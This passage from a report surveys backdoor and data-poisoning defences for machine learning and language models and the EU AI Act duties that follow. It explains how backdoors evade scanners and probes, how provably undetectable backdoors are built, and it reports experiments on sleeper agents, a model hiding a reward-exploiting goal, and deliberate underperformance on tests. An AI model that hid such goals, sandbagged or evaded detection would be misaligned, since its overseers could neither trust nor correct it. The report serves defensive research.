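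The guarantees for conversation are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also divided a set of human preference ratings into 20 groups and trained chat models on them. Against nine altered ratings, they could certify the first token of an answer for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A second round of voting between the two leading tokens raised this to between 42% and 62%, but on average the guarantee covered only about the first token. In practice, voting gave more protection than it guaranteed. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the ratings to make a model mention a chosen name or topic, the highest success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. No certificate covers an attack that large, so a different attack might succeed more often.

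These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. The 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, and if that model already has a backdoor, they may all vote for the attacker's answer. Because the vote would be unanimous, that answer would receive the largest possible certificate.

The certificate would extend to pretraining only if every voter were pretrained separately. If the largest dataset in the 250-document experiments were split into groups of 12 billion tokens, the amount used for the smallest model, there would be 21 voters, and the certificate would protect against at most ten poisoned documents.

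Differential privacy can cover pretraining without a vote. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, and warns that applying the method only during fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected. But with the one-in-a-million starting chance used above, the bound is informative for 250 poisoned documents only if γ is below about 0.055 per document. For large neural networks, γ is usually 1 or more.

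No published certificate therefore covers an attack of 250 documents in pretraining, although theory doesn't rule one out. In ordinary training, an attacker needs a nearly constant number of documents however large the dataset is, but with voting the tolerable number can grow with the data, because more text makes more groups. Five hundred groups of 12 billion tokens each would need 6 trillion tokens, and large developers already train on more than that. However, this would produce 500 voting models of about 600 million parameters each, instead of the far more capable single model that the same text could train.

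## Finding and removing a backdoor after training

Someone who downloads a finished model had no influence on its training, and its developer can't be sure that the training data was clean, so both may want to examine the model itself. Ordinary tests are little help in finding a backdoor. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, and an unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%. Specialised detectors usually need the model's weights and, as Li and colleagues note, a small set of clean data.

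### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, treats the unknown trigger as a quantity to solve for. Bolun Wang and colleagues published the classic version, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It takes an image classifier's weights and some clean images. For each class c, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put every image in that class:

minimise Σ L( F_Θ(x′), c ) + λ‖m‖ over m and p, where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

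F_Θ is the model and L the loss, as before. The mask m sets which pixels of the image x the patch covers, p holds the patch's colours, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. The search works like training, except that it changes the input and keeps the parameters fixed. Suppose a patch must cover about 100 pixels to make a digit classifier label every image a 3, and about as many for most other digits, but only 4 pixels to make it label every image a 7. The defender would then suspect a backdoor that targets the 7, and could test the 4-pixel patch as a candidate trigger.

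Backdoor triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. One method starts with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary at each position, adjusts the weights, and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token.

The most extensive tests come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. In each round, NIST trained a mixture of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to run on models the teams had never seen. The score was usually the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists results for trigger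 reconstruction in 17 of the 26 rounds. In 15 of them, the best team scored 0.9 or more. The lowest best score in any listed round was 0.71, for models that recognise hackers' network traffic. The list includes only rounds in which the method did acceptably, so it somewhat overstates how well the method works.

The search works best when the trigger is small and always the same. Reese and colleagues add that it works less well when several triggers lead to the same answer, or when the trigger resembles ordinary data. It can also be slow. Existing scanners needed 50 hours on average for one object detection model, until a team cut this to a few minutes by examining only the most promising parts of the picture. Clean models also caused false alarms, because many have natural weaknesses that work like triggers, as the tennis ball does for models trained on ImageNet.

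TrojAI's other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and did well on small models when the teams had similar clean and backdoored models to learn from, but it did worse on larger models.

### Scanners for language models

BAIT, which won TrojAI's language model rounds, searches for the output the attacker chose instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence in response to a trigger gives each next word an unusually high probability once the sentence has begun, even without the trigger. The scanner therefore gives the model ordinary prompts, tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer, and follows the most likely continuations. If one continuation keeps a very high probability across many unrelated prompts, the scanner flags the model.

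Across 125 models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and the output together. Three of the models were commercial ones accessible only through OpenAI's interface. However, every backdoor in the test produced a fixed text. If a backdoor wrote different insecure code each time, there would be no single sentence for BAIT to find.

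In TrojAI's language model round, four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00, but NIST had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, and the scores dropped, in the worst case to about the level of guessing. There were only 12 of these models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop still matters because the most successful backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining worked on only 51% of single tries, which would have made it too unreliable to be included in the official test. Less reliable backdoors made much less difference in a round on question answering, where the median AUC fell by under 0.05.

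Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research on a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner exploits language models' tendency to memorise training text. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and checks whether any of these strings changes the model's output and internal attention patterns as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It also found a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models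 would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

The scanner depends on memorisation, which varies between backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) sampled 512 outputs from one of their own backdoored models, and only one output contained anything relevant.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a scanner that uses only the model's weights. It scores every token in the vocabulary without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An attacker who knows the method can train the model so that another token ranks first overall, although the trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the network.

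### Comparing activity inside the network

A network may give a poisoned picture and a clean one the same label based on different features, and its internal activity can reveal the difference. Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, needs the trained model and the training data. For each class, the defender runs all the training examples with that label through the network, records the activity of the last hidden layer, and sorts the results into two groups. In a clean class, the split is usually arbitrary. If an attacker has added other digits with a trigger and a false "7" label to the training data, the real 7s tend to form one group and the mislabelled digits a smaller one. The method produces a list of suspicious training examples, which the developer can delete before retraining.

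Someone who has only the finished model can't use this method. It also needs enough poisoned examples to form a group, and 250 documents among 260 million are unlikely to form one. The method is harder to apply to language models, because they have no fixed classes to examine one at a time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that a trigger makes a harmful request look like a harmless one in the model's internal activity. A detector that looks for an unusual group could therefore miss these requests.

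Haselhorst and colleagues don't need the training data because they compare the suspect model with a clean one. They train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models differ. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a prompt was obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger produced a very large difference, and prompts that were only related to it produced a small but noticeable one.

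The output is a ranked list of topics for a person to investigate. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 means that everything related to the backdoor is at the top. Random order would have scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The method only helps if the prompts include something close to the trigger, and the researchers had added a few groups of such prompts by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is a random string of characters.

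### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, usually as a weighted sum:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of numbers that describes the activity in one layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b from examples of the two states to be distinguished. The defender needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals. A probe scores each input, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving it before release, because the backdoored state only appears when someone types the trigger.

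Labelled examples of an unknown backdoor are hard to get, but defenders can sometimes train a probe on examples that don't contain the trigger. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on generic pairs, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one example and "no" in the other. The probes detected when the sleeper agents from Anthropic's 2024 persistence experiment were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99.

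TrojAI's evaluators found that a probe's success depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. They gave their probes labelled examples with the real trigger, and put decoy phrases in the clean examples so that the probes couldn't rely on reacting to any odd text. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's response had always come immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it had come at a random point later in the text. An attacker can easily make this change. Halloran and Bhatt also cite later work in which detection depended heavily on the share of training data that was poisoned.

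Detecting that a backdoor is active doesn't necessarily show how to turn it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Many internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching those features off rarely stopped the models from changing language. Switching off features in the main stream of information that passes between layers was more effective.

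### Exercises with a hidden behaviour

In the TrojAI rounds, the teams knew that about half the models had backdoors, and they had example models to practise on. In other exercises, a team has to work out what is wrong with a single model. In a 2024 competition, organisers planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier, 4 of them with secret triggers, and contestants tried to produce pictures that would reveal the triggers to people. Reese and colleagues describe the second-placed entry. When 100 people chose the trigger from eight options, 92% recognised a clownfish from its picture but only 3% recognised an apple, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

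In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. This is encouraging for developers, who have that access, but much less so for customers, who usually don't. The hidden goal also affected many ordinary answers, which made it easier to find than a backdoor would be.

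The searchers did worse in a later exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained some models to deliberately underperform on tests under certain conditions, and the other team could not reliably distinguish them from models without this training. Probes seemed promising but gave false alarms.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient detector, existing or future, can find certain backdoors. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company wants to secretly sell applicants a service that changes a few digits in an application so that the classifier approves it.

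Their first construction uses a digital signature. The company adds a hidden check to the classifier for whether the least significant digits of an application are a valid signature for the rest of it. If they are, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures, so the bank could test applications for years without finding one on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Even seeing some doctored applications wouldn't help the bank make another. This works for any classifier, but the proof assumes that the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. An expert who inspects the parameters might notice the check.

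The second construction withstands inspection of both the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models that start from random numbers and then train a layer on top of them. The company uses the agreed algorithm and untampered data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a slight hidden pattern. The key lets the company calculate a small change to any input that reverses the model's answer. To tell the numbers from truly random ones without the key, an inspector would have to solve a problem on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

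Both results assume that the attacker controls the training process, and both would fail if the cryptographic assumptions turned out to be false. A bank could also defeat the second construction by supplying the random numbers itself and checking that the company had used them. The proof against full inspection covers only simple networks. In 2024, however, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, aiming to prevent a defender from activating the backdoor even with full access to the weights.

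An outsider who only supplies data has much less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor through the labels or responses in the training data cannot use a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If training on m labelled examples teaches a model to tell triggers from other inputs, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and get a model that can also tell them apart.

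Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, the backdoor responded if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other version used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, a rule of the kind used in cryptography. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The defender's models also did no better than chance.

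The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and getting them is usually the hard part. For backdoors that need several words to appear together, an existing reconstruction method produced good enough examples for triggers of up to eight words, though the defender then needed about three times as many examples. The method mostly failed with ten words.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

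*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor that no test can detect. It compares this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The method works when the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical pattern.

Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function, such as a weighted sum of the numbers in x. Then for any u,

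f(x) = f(u) + f(x − u)

To evaluate a suspicious input x, the defender picks a random u, runs the model on u and x − u, and adds the two outputs. If the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, and u and x − u each look like ordinary inputs, the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with other values of u and taking the median of the sums removes nearly all the remaining error. The model never receives x itself, so the defender avoids any answer an attacker planted there.

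Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for correct answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a broader class that includes short decision trees. The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights. But someone who knows the answers are nearly linear could also train a simple linear model from scratch, so the method is useful only when it takes fewer resources than that. Nobody knows a function of this kind for the right reply to a chat message, so the proofs don't extend to language models.

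In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to the input. It requires fewer assumptions about the answers, but it works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who expects the noise can use a larger trigger.

### Repairing the model

Further training on clean data is the simplest repair, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived it. Selective Amnesia, a more drastic method from TrojAI, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels to erase both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Its developers report good results on images and text.

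Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to serve the backdoor, often those that are inactive on clean data. In a TrojAI round on street sign classifiers, simple pruning still let 24% of attacks succeed and left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%. A more elaborate method, which corrects the network's internal activity as it processes each picture, cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. Training this method used 288 other street sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few defenders have a comparable set.

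The table gives Halloran and Bhatt's results for four defences against five kinds of backdoor in four chat models. The times come from one test on a single graphics processor and include both training and answering the test prompts.

| Defence | Average attack success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rounding the weights to fewer digits | 71.5% | 4.7 minutes |
| Training for consistency between layers (CROW) | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
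| Changing how randomly the model picks words | 67.1% | 6.1 minutes |
| Filtering suspicious words as the model writes (CleanGen) | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

CleanGen did best, but it made answering about 100 times slower, and the slowdown would last as long as the model was in use. Halloran and Bhatt were promoting their own rewriting method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Removing a backdoor is much easier when the defender knows the trigger. The defender can then add the trigger to ordinary examples, keep the correct labels, and train the model to ignore it. One TrojAI team used reconstructed triggers to do this for text classifiers and cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

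Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model without retraining it, for instance by adjusting the parameters to raise the loss on those examples while keeping it low on others. In 2024 Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to the poisoned examples in a model's training data. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly generous computing budget. A likely reason is that making a model worse at reproducing the poisoned examples doesn't teach it the right response to the trigger.

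Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely is still an unsolved problem. A low attack success rate after repair means that the tested triggers now rarely work, but other ways of activating the backdoor may remain.

### When a dataset turns out to be poisoned

Retraining without the poisoned data is the most dependable repair, provided the developer has found nearly all of it. The work involved depends on where the poison was. If it was in a fine-tuning dataset, the developer can roll back to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning, which may take only hours. Rolling back helps much less if the poison was in the pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered through that data at random, the first will on average appear after 1/251 of the training, or about 0.4%, so hardly any saved version of the model is clean.

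As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the largest model in the 250-document experiments, that is

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²²

A modern graphics processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, which would cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour, before any post-training. The largest commercial models take well over a thousand times as much computation, so training one would cost more than $42 million at the same rate. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues suggested reducing such costs by training separate models on separate parts of the data and retraining only the affected ones. Scattered poison defeats this method too, because 250 documents divided at random among 20 parts will almost certainly affect all of them.

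Retraining can take weeks or months, and an operator whose model is already in use has to act sooner. The quickest step is to switch to an earlier version or another model that was not trained on the poisoned dataset. If there isn't one, the operator can restrict what the model can do, for example by stopping an agent from downloading and running scripts.

The poisoned examples often reveal both the trigger and the intended behaviour, so the operator can measure the attack success rate and compare it with that of an unaffected model. By Kaneko's argument, the operator could also train a filter to recognise triggers if it had enough of these examples. Blocking only the exact trigger is a weak measure, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that other words could also activate the backdoors it tested. Some poisoned examples don't contain the trigger,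 and these give less guidance. After any repair, the operator should measure the success rate again, using variations on the trigger and many tries per prompt.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can withdraw the file, warn users and release a repaired version, but can't recall the copies people have downloaded or the models they have fine-tuned from them.

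## What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires a high-risk AI system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. This standard is more flexible than requiring a guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. No known method can guarantee that for a large model, so such a requirement would keep most large models off the market. The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment of July 2026, postponed the duty until December 2027 at the earliest, so no court has had to apply it and lawyers can only argue from its wording and purpose.

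A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. That leaves out many of the systems in the poisoning experiments. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) places spam filters in the group with no mandatory requirements. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines that treat them as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other materials suggest such uses are feasible.

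A tool that ranks job applications is a more useful example here than a spam filter, because it is high-risk and learns from text that outsiders write.

### Accidents and attacks

Article 15(4) requires resilience against "errors, faults or inconsistencies". Article 15(5) requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Nolte and colleagues interpret the robustness duty in 15(4) as covering accidents and the cybersecurity duty in 15(5) as covering deliberate attacks. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resilience to both, so engineers and lawyers can easily misunderstand each other.

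The drafting history supports this interpretation. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI still listed resistance to attacks under robustness and accuracy, but its first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. But the division fits poorly with the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of a cyber threat includes accidents. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under a Cybersecurity Act scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them.

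Poisoning is deliberate, so it falls mainly under 15(5). But the same bad example can fall under either paragraph, depending on why someone created it. Suppose 50 applications in the recruitment tool's training data have the wrong rating. 15(4) applies if a recruiter entered the ratings by mistake, and 15(5) applies if a saboteur changed them. The provider often can't tell which happened. Chen and colleagues found known scam addresses in the output of four commercial models, but couldn't establish whether the scammers had meant to affect any training data.

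For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15(4) also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Taken literally, this concerns the system's own outputs. The false reports that spammers sent to Gmail came from outside, so that kind of attack fits Article 15(5) better.

An attacker can also exploit a feedback loop. Suppose the recruitment tool retrains every month on the applicants who were invited to interview, and recruiters look only at the top tenth of its ranking. A group of strong applicants puts the same unusual phrase in their CVs. The tool ranks them highly because of their qualifications, recruiters invite them, and the next version learns to associate the phrase with success. Weaker applicants can then use the phrase to raise their ranking. Every label in the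 training data is correct, and the tool's own ranking determined which applicants recruiters saw. Both paragraphs probably apply to this case, although the Act doesn't address the overlap.

### How much resilience is enough

Nolte and colleagues point out that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. They conclude that the robustness duty, which covers accidents, is stricter, perhaps because a provider has more control over its own errors than over other people's attacks. The words could support the opposite conclusion, since "as possible" excuses a provider that has done everything feasible and "resilient" alone does not. Their interpretation is nevertheless more convincing, because Article 15(5) requires technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A provider that can't tell accidents from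 attacks would be wise to meet the stricter standard for both.

Two other articles help define "appropriate". Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires them to manage risks throughout the system's life, to balance the Act's requirements against each other, and to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". Nolte and colleagues infer that the law doesn't expect a complex model to resist every attack. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

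Teichmann compares this standard with a principle from safety engineering, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Act doesn't contain that principle, but a regulator might well reason similarly. Checking a downloaded dataset against its published hashes takes almost no effort, so a provider would struggle to justify skipping it. Training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote is at the other extreme. On small photographs, this method greatly reduced accuracy and guaranteed protection against only a few altered images. A recruitment tool that lost so much accuracy could harm more applicants than a typical attacker would, and Article 15 also requires accuracy.

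Many defences fall between these extremes. Halloran and Bhatt's method of rewriting fine-tuning data, for example, more than halved the average success rate of backdoors but took longer than ordinary training. Whether such a method counts as an "appropriate" measure probably depends on how much harm the system could do and whether other providers have adopted the method. Teichmann expects the standard to rise as defences improve, so a risk that is acceptable today may not be in a few years.

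His account gives less guidance on risks that nobody can remove. He suggests that a provider could call such a risk acceptable until someone finds a solution, but also that a system shouldn't go into use if the best available measures leave an unacceptable risk. A hidden backdoor in a large model could fit either description. The sensible test is what would happen if someone activated it. A backdoor could do limited damage in a tool that only suggests the order in which recruiters read applications, provided they read all of them. A backdoor in a system that controls part of an electricity grid could cause a blackout, so the provider might have to restrict what the system can do.

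### What "where appropriate" leaves open

The last part of Article 15(5) requires technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" a list of attacks that includes data poisoning. Signed datasets and filtering can help prevent poisoning, scanners can detect it, and retraining can resolve it. Limits on the commands an agent may run can control the damage.

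Nolte and colleagues interpret the passage containing "where appropriate" as requiring the provider to assess the training data, the ready-made parts, the model and its inputs individually, and then combine the results into an assessment of the whole system. On that view, a provider could not ignore poisoning merely because an attack seems unlikely. A hospital that trains only on its own well-protected records might need fewer measures than a company that collects text from the web, but it would still have to show that it had considered the risk of poisoning.

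Assessing each component separately can miss attacks that depend on a combination of harmless-looking parts. Simin Chen and colleagues prepared models whose backdoors did nothing until an ordinary, untampered compiler had processed the models. Clarke and colleagues found that the effect of one poisoned dataset appeared only after they had mixed it with clean data. A provider therefore needs to test the finished system as well as its parts.

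The accuracy and consistency requirements offer little protection against backdoors. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but this declaration can be true of a backdoored system if the trigger never occurs in the test data. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring consistency by how much a system's performance varies over time, which an unused backdoor does not affect. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not explicitly mention cybersecurity.

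### Who counts as an attacker

Suppose the developer of the recruitment tool collects career advice from the web. The owner of one site has filled it with false claims about the graduates of a rival college, hoping that AI systems will learn them. The owner may lawfully edit the site, and the developer chose to copy it. Whether the owner is an "unauthorised third party" depends on whether the term refers to authorisation to edit the site or to influence the tool.

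If "unauthorised" means lacking permission to access a computer, the owner isn't unauthorised, because nobody broke into anything. If it means lacking permission to change how the AI system behaves, the owner is unauthorised. The broader meaning makes more sense of the Act. Article 15(5) names data poisoning, and the narrow meaning would exclude one of the easiest ways to do it. The narrow meaning would also exclude buying a lapsed domain and replacing its pictures, because the buyer owns the domain. Recital 76 supports the broader meaning too, since it refers to "malicious third parties" and gives data poisoning as an example of a cyberattack. Recitals explain a law's purpose but aren't binding.

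If the site owner sincerely believes the false claims, there is no attack, and the provider has to treat the claims as errors under Article 15(4) and the rules on data quality. An artist who uses Nightshade to protect pictures from scraping is a harder case, because the artist intends to affect the model but may not want to harm its users. Article 15 determines only what the provider has to guard against, not what the artist may do, and a provider that scrapes pictures can foresee that some will be altered this way.

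Insiders fit the wording of Article 15(5) less well. An employee who rates applications might plant a backdoor in the training data. That employee has permission to edit the data, though not for that purpose, and is hardly a "third party" to the employer. Recital 76 also refers to third parties. If Article 15(4) covers only accidents, as Nolte and colleagues argue, neither paragraph covers sabotage by staff.

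There are at least two ways to close this gap. The list in Article 15(5) includes attacks on training data without specifying who carries them out, and the general duty in Article 15(1) to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity isn't limited to attacks by outsiders. Article 9 also requires the provider to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the alleged sabotage at ByteDance makes it hard to call insider attacks unforeseeable. A provider that ignored insiders would take a considerable legal risk, but a regulator that relied only on the first sentence of Article 15(5) would give the provider a respectable defence.

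### Attacks that the list doesn't name

The Act defines model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". That is narrower than the usual technical meaning, which Nolte and colleagues describe as manipulation of the trained model. If a provider downloads a backdoored language model and fine-tunes it on job applications, the definition fits because the model is a component used in training, but it doesn't literally fit if the provider runs the model unchanged, since no training takes place. The definition is also a poor fit for malicious updates in federated learning, a corrupted loss function, or a backdoor added by a compiler.

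The term "model flaws", at the end of the list, may cover some of these attacks. Nolte and colleagues note that the term has no established meaning in machine learning and suggest it means flaws that let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI. A backdoor in a finished model would qualify however it got there. The list only gives examples, and the general duty in Article 15(5) covers any attempt by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, including attacks the list doesn't name.

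Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if replacing the AI model with rules written by people would remove it. Applicants could no longer poison the recruitment tool if it followed fixed rules, so that vulnerability is AI-specific. A stolen password that lets someone edit the tool's files would be just as dangerous after the replacement, so it is an ordinary system vulnerability. The provider still has to address it, but the list of AI-specific measures doesn't apply.

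Article 15(5) also omits organisational measures. It mentions only technical solutions, whereas Article 15(4) requires "technical and organisational measures" against accidents. Other EU laws on security, including the General Data Protection Regulation, require both. Many precautions against poisoning are organisational, such as deciding who may change the training data or having a second person approve each new source. Nolte and colleagues consider the omission less serious because deployers, the organisations that use a system, must take organisational measures under Article 26. That duty helps little against poisoning, which has usually happened before the deployer receives the system.

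Article 17 is probably a better answer. It requires providers to have a quality management system, including procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and filtering data. The draft European standard prEN 18282 covers both organisational and technical solutions.

### Poisoned data and the duty of data quality

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for managing training, validation and testing data, which include considering where the data came from and how they cleaned and labelled it. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. These rules apply whether or not anyone has attacked the data, so a provider that broke them couldn't excuse itself by blaming an attacker.

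A dataset can meet Article 10 and still be poisoned. Flipped labels are errors, but clean-label attacks use no wrong labels, and Draganov and colleagues passed on a fondness for Ronald Reagan through answers that looked like ordinary short replies. A provider could examine either of these last two kinds of dataset carefully and find nothing to correct.

The two articles can also conflict. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures against them. These measures may involve giving more weight to examples from under-represented groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that such methods can amplify poisoned examples, and that defences against poisoning can remove legitimate data from minority groups. The Act leaves the provider to find an "appropriate balance" and record the reasons for it in the technical documentation.

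A provider that starts from somebody else's model can examine the few thousand applications it uses for fine-tuning, but not the billions of words used for pretraining, which the original developer usually keeps secret. How far Article 10 applies to that earlier training is unclear.

### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties that the 2026 amendment didn't postpone. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" have a cybersecurity duty. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training the largest model in the 250-document experiments took about one five-hundredth of that number. The duty wouldn't cover a backdoor in a model of that size unless the Commission had designated the model as having systemic risk for another reason.

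Article 55 requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for these models and their physical infrastructure. Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" demands less than the "appropriate" level required for high-risk systems. They note that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions use one word for both, which suggests the English difference is accidental. They also infer that the attacks listed in Article 15 count as cyberattacks under Article 55. But there is no robustness duty for general-purpose models, so accidental contamination of their training data isn't covered in the same way.

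The Commission's code of practice sets out how providers can meet these duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, its security measures concentrate on preventing people from stealing or copying a model's weights. That does little against poisoning, where the harmful material comes from outside. The code does list checking training data for tampering among its measures against insiders, and training data curation among its possible safety measures.

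The code requires every provider to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Poisoning isn't one of them, but it could be a source of one, for example if a backdoor made an agent escape its operator's control. Article 55 requires providers to assess both systemic risks and their sources.

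Providers can rely on an approved code to show compliance, but only a harmonised standard brings a formal presumption of conformity with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code gives that presumption, but the recitals of the 2026 regulation contradict them.

### Who answers for a poisoned component

A provider that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model is responsible for the whole system. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company plants a backdoor that no efficient test can find. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, and a bank that puts the classifier into service under its own name is the provider, even though the company did all the training.

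The bank can't defend itself by saying that it trusted the contractor, but it can argue that it took every appropriate measure. Testing the classifier would never have exposed the backdoor. The bank could have supplied the random numbers used in training and checked that the contractor used them, which would have defeated one of the two backdoor constructions. The law expects this of a bank only if the precaution is part of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and a method known mainly to cryptographers probably isn't yet.

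The 2026 regulation strengthens a provider's position with its suppliers. Under the amended Article 25, a provider and anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. If someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, they become its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Breaking these rules can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

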